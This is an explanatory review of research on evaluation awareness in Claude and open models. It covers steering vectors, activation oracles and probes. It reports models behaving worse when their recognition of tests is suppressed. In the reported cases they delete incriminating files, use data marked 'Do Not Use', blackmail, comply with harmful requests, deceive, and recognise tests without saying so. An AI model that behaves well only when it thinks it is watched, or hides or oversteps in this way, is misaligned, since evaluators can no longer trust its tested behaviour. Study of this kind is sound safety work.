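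Anthropic then chose 14 vectors to inhibit. Ten were autoencoder features with labels such as "Living in a simulation or dream". Four of these came from this comparison and six from less systematic searches. The other four vectors were contrast vectors, each computed by subtracting the activation at the end of one short prompt from the activation at the end of another. The Testing vs. Conversation vector, for example, compares a statement that the assistant is undergoing a simulated test with a statement that it is talking to a user. Anthropic inhibited each vector separately, at every token position.

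The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Without steering, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. Inhibiting any of the 14 vectors significantly reduced these mentions. The misbehavior rate rose to 8–9% at most, and for most vectors it was either zero or between 1% and 5%. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

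As a control, Anthropic perturbed the model along ten random features of the same length as the selected ones. The random features reduced mentions of tests less than the selected ones did and caused no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the content of the selected features mattered. The control is weaker for the contrast vectors because Anthropic did not give them a standard length, so a contrast vector that had a larger effect than another may just have been longer.

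The effect also depended on the test. In 50 scenarios that offered a chance to sabotage research, the unsteered model mentioned a test every time and never misbehaved. Inhibition produced misaligned actions in at most a few of the 50, compared with over 40% for Sonnet 4. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test only 10% of the time, and inhibition produced no misaligned actions.

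Every vector made the model write less about tests, but only some changed its behaviour. Anthropic suggests that some features may relate mainly to mentioning a test and others to recognising one. The fifty neurons in Qwen3-4B that controlled the wording of a refusal were similar, since the model usually still declined without them. If a vector only stops the model from mentioning a test, the model's recognition of the test could still affect its behaviour by another route.

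In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students and can delete the incriminating files without a trace. The model refused to delete them and did not mention a test. After Anthropic inhibited the Testing vs. Conversation vector, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken awareness of the test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual even when the unsteered model misbehaves. Anthropic acknowledges that the intervention may have degraded the model's reasoning.

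### What the effective vectors represent

Anthropic also inhibited the vectors during 50 longer audits, in which another AI model plays the other parts in a scenario and flags worrying behaviour. Two vectors each increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One was the feature for fake or suspicious content, and the other was Fictional vs. Real, which compares a statement that a scenario is fictional with a statement that it is real. The strongest effects were clearly outside the range that random features produced. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and did not pursue harmful aims of its own.

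In one of these audits, the model had to train a content filter and had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data out. When the feature for fake content was inhibited, it used the data and wrote that doing so violated the policy, so inhibition had not erased its knowledge of the rule.

It is harder to know what the inhibition did remove. A feature that responds to false statements and fraud could help a model notice suspicious requests in both real use and tests. Suppressing it would then make the model more compliant in both settings, and the steered result would overstate how badly the unsteered model behaves in deployment. Anthropic considered whether its vectors mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, and thought this unlikely because neither the contrast prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct. That argument does not rule out an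 effect on general suspicion, which is neither ethical behaviour nor awareness of a test.

To check whether the features also matter without steering, Anthropic collected ten responses to each of the 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention a test, activity in the four features from the training comparison was slightly better than chance at predicting which would be misaligned. The prediction was weaker when Anthropic used only the prompts. These results are consistent with the features playing a small role in ordinary behaviour, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

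Inhibiting almost any of the vectors stopped the earlier version from mentioning tests and increased its misaligned actions more than the final version's, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that do not depend on evaluation awareness. However, the test-related features also grew stronger over the same period, and a subtraction that removes all of a weak signal leaves part of a stronger one. The final version may therefore have misbehaved less partly because it still recognised more of the tests.

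### Random vectors in Claude Opus 4.5

For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic changed how it selected features. It looked for features that best separated transcripts in which a model was aware of a test from those in which it was not, then picked notable ones by hand. It also used four contrast vectors, two of which were averages over many pairs of prompts from Hua, Qin and colleagues. Their paper *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) had reported that steering can weaken evaluation-aware behaviour. The size of each subtraction was a quarter of the average length of the activations at the middle layer, roughly the most that could be subtracted before the model produced strange output.

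In the audits, inhibition typically reduced mentions of tests and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Random features had similar but weaker effects on both. Anthropic infers that some of the change, though probably not all of it, came from pushing the activations outside their normal range. Pushing them out of range is spoofing rather than the loss of a signal, and only the difference between the effects of selected and random vectors is evidence about evaluation awareness. Steering slightly increased the model's existing kinds of misbehaviour but produced no new or extreme ones.

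Two other tests show how easily such damage could be mistaken for a result. In one, a developer instructs the model to mislead users, and in the other, a user insists on something impossible. Inhibiting several of the vectors made the model fail more often to tell users about the instructions in the first test and push back less firmly in the second. But the unsteered model had rarely mentioned a test in either setting, some vectors improved its behaviour, and random vectors sometimes changed the scores by as much. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was unlikely to have a severe effect on these tests.

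The results were clearer in three scenarios where the model often mentions tests. Inhibition made no difference in the scenarios about research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. In the third, inhibiting some vectors slightly increased blackmail, while inhibiting random features did not.

### One effective vector in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a better-matched control. Anthropic dropped the autoencoder features and kept the four contrast vectors. It built its random vectors the same way, from pairs of sentences on unrelated subjects, such as a train arriving at a station and one leaving it. It subtracted the vectors at every layer, at a strength of about a tenth of the average activation length.

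Testing vs. Conversation had a clear effect in the audits. It reduced mentions of tests and moderately raised misaligned behaviour, to a rate above unsteered Opus 4.5's but below unsteered Sonnet 4.5's. The other three vectors and the random ones had much smaller effects. Fictional vs. Real was one of the two most effective vectors in the Sonnet 4.5 audits but did little in Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic built it from the same pair of sentences for both models. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a vector that worked in one model will work in the next.

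The three failures could mean that those vectors do not represent anything Opus 4.6 uses to recognise tests, or that each vector is one of several parallel pathways and the others still carry the recognition when Anthropic inhibits one. To find out, Anthropic would have to inhibit the vectors together and compare the result with that of inhibiting a matched set of random vectors together, but in all three cards it inhibited them one at a time.

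Most of the rise in misaligned behaviour came from cooperation with harmful requests and harmful system prompts. Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than ordinary tests indicate. Alternatively, considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would also do this in deployment, and the steered result would overstate its willingness to help with misuse there. If the first explanation is right, the unsteered model would comply with realistic harmful requests that do not resemble a test about as often as the steered model complies in the audits, whereas if the second is right, it would comply less often.

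General damage is a less likely explanation here than in Opus 4.5, because the random vectors had little effect and inhibition did not change the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about laboratory biology. Anthropic included these questions to see whether the model was deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous knowledge, and found no sign that it was.

In the sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios, inhibiting some vectors greatly reduced mentions of tests, but misaligned behaviour stayed near zero. This suggests that the good behaviour does not depend on recognising the test, but only if inhibition stopped the recognition as well as the mentions. Anthropic checked whether it did for blackmail.

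### Awareness that the model does not mention

The check used an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words. Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each response to the blackmail scenario and had the oracle describe the activation at each one. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that any of these descriptions mentioned awareness of a test, the response was counted as showing test awareness.

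By this measure, unsteered Opus 4.6 was nearly always aware of the test, often without mentioning it. Inhibiting Testing vs. Conversation almost eliminated the mentions and substantially reduced the unspoken awareness, which still remained fairly common. The model's continued good behaviour in this scenario is therefore poor evidence that it would behave well if it did not recognise a test.

This is the closest any of the Claude experiments comes to finding a second channel, but there are two other explanations. The subtraction may have been too small to remove all of a single signal, as in the earlier example. Or the scoring rule may have inflated the rate. If the oracle wrongly mentions a test for 2% of tokens, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in 50 tokens is

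1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

So a model with no awareness could score 64%. The rule also compresses differences. If the share of tokens with a positive description falls from 10% to 2%, the share of responses counted as aware falls only from 99% to 64%. Requiring three positive descriptions would separate these two cases much better, with 89% and 8% of responses counted as aware. Running the oracle on ordinary conversations would show how often it mentions a test when there is none.

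Anthropic used an activation verbaliser on Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside guide to that model's system card, describes the verbaliser as an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to summarise the activation at a single token in words. The verbaliser may invent things, so Anthropic counts a concept as solid evidence only if it keeps appearing across positions, a stricter rule than accepting one description out of 50. *Overview*, from the same guide, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts the model privately considered whether it was being tested.

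As another safeguard, Anthropic's 2026 work on natural language autoencoders pairs a verbaliser with a second model that tries to rebuild the activation from the written description alone. If the description leaves out much of what the activation encodes, the reconstruction should be poor. But a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every statement in the description is true and, as with a probe, it doesn't show that the model uses the information.

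Anthropic has also looked for unspoken awareness in what a model is close to writing. With Sonnet 4.5, it exaggerated the difference between the model's next-token scores and those of an earlier model:

amplified = final + α(final − earlier)

If a word has a logit of 2 in the earlier model and 3 in the final one, α = 1 gives it a logit of 4. The amplified model mentioned tests more often and sooner, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 had not called a test. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the recognition was already present. Alternatively, the final model may have been slightly more inclined to mention tests in any scenario of this kind, and the formula may have exaggerated this tendency.

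Anthropic had Opus 4.5 write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In scenarios where the model often mentions tests, the invented user sometimes said outright that the conversation was a test, and in rare cases gave instructions for grading the transcript.

### Later Claude models and outside criticism

Anthropic repeated the inhibition experiment on Mythos Preview and then on Claude Opus 4.7, using the same three contrast vectors. Alignment became slightly worse in Mythos Preview, and deception rose more in Opus 4.7 than it had in earlier models. The rise in deception is more worrying than the compliance with harmful requests that made up most of the effect in Opus 4.6, because evaluators rely on what a model writes to check its behaviour. Random vectors explained part of the change in Opus 4.5, so how much of the rise in Opus 4.7 reflects evaluation awareness depends on how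 far it exceeds their effect.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz commented on the earlier results and agreed with Anthropic that evaluation awareness was not yet distorting its tests much. He predicted that later Opus models would recognise tests better but mention them less, partly for strategic reasons and partly because recognition would become too automatic to need stating. The next few models only partly fit this prediction. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic found more mentions of tests in Opus 4.8 than in Opus 4.7 or Mythos Preview, although results from Petri, an open-source auditing tool, suggested the opposite.

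Anthropic refers to "concerning hints related to evaluation awareness" in Opus 4.8. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic underestimates the problem. It also cautions that reading a model's written reasoning misses anything the model does not write down, and that most of the AI evaluators come from the Claude family. If the evaluators share assumptions with the model they judge, their agreement with one another is weak evidence. The same concern applies to the test of unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6, where another Claude model graded the oracle's descriptions.

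The critique claims that some of the conclusions are stated more confidently than the methods allow, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The summary reproduced in *Claude Fable 5* reports that Mythos 5, a newer model in the same family, also shows significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading, and does not always mention either.

### Detecting, mentioning and steering in open models

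Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, so outside researchers can't repeat the Claude experiments and have studied open models instead. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in Llama-3.3-70B, though this doesn't show that the model uses the distinction. The title of a June 2026 study by Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, suggests why a single measure of it may be inadequate.

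Heidari and colleagues compared three measures in the same models, which came from the Qwen, Olmo, Gemma and Nemotron families and had 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts; the two prompts in each pair differed only in whether they described a real user or an evaluator. They then tested whether the probe could separate real chatbot conversations from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark.

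At its best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models. This slightly overstates its performance, because the best layer was picked by its results on the same test. At several other layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank the prompts backwards. The real conversations and the benchmark prompts also differ in topic, style and length. Because the 16 pairs did not differ in these ways, Heidari and colleagues think the probe is unlikely to depend mainly on such differences, though they cite other work warning that a prompt's format can mislead such probes.

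The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts and had GPT-5.4 score each response from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (changing its behaviour strategically because of the test). At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. The probe also predicted poorly which responses would mention a test. The rank correlation between its scores and GPT-5.4's was below 0.19 in every model and layer, and in four of the six models it was no higher than for random directions.

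These low correlations are weaker evidence of separate signals than they appear. If 5% of responses score above zero, even a probe that ranked all of them ahead of the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.38. The comparison also included only test prompts, so it shows that the probe can't predict which tests a model will mention, but not whether recognising a test makes the model more likely to mention it.

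Heidari and colleagues then steered four of the models towards the "evaluator" end of the probe's direction. Although this direction barely predicted mentions of a test, steering along it raised the average score for such mentions by about 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often returned nothing.

This tests sufficiency, whereas Anthropic's inhibition experiments come closer to testing necessity. Steering the open models in the opposite direction did not consistently reduce mentions, but the models made almost none to begin with. Heidari and colleagues also steered much more strongly, adding vectors as long as the average activation, four times the relative strength that Anthropic used at one layer of Opus 4.5. A vector that large may activate a route that the model never uses on its own, as happened in the tiny network built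 by Grant and colleagues.

### Test recognition during Olmo's training

Olmo's developers have released versions of the model from several stages of training, so researchers can see when test recognition appears. The base model goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimisation, then a final stage that produces a model that reasons in writing. The table gives the share of responses to MASK prompts in which GPT-5.4 found some sign of evaluation awareness.

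| Stage | Olmo3-7B | Olmo3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| Reasoning | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The probe could already separate tests from ordinary conversations in the base versions, and it improved after supervised fine-tuning. From that stage on, its direction hardly changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 between any two later versions. Its similarity to the direction in the base version was only 0.72 in the smaller model and 0.83 in the larger one. Supervised fine-tuning therefore seems to have reshaped an existing distinction.

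The effect of steering, by contrast, grew at every stage in Olmo3-7B. Heidari and colleagues describe this as the general pattern in their abstract, but their results for Olmo3-32B contradict it. In that model, the effect was largest in the base version, fell after supervised fine-tuning, stayed about the same through preference optimisation and rose again in the reasoning version. Its highest value was still below the smaller model's lowest. The comparison between sizes is uneven because the researchers steered layers throughout most of the smaller model but only layers 22 to 40 of the larger one.

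The direction stayed almost the same after supervised fine-tuning but its effect changed, so the later training stages must have altered something else. Later layers may have come to respond more strongly to the signal, or writing out its reasoning may give a model more text in which to mention a test. Scoring only the final answers of the reasoning versions would help separate these two explanations.
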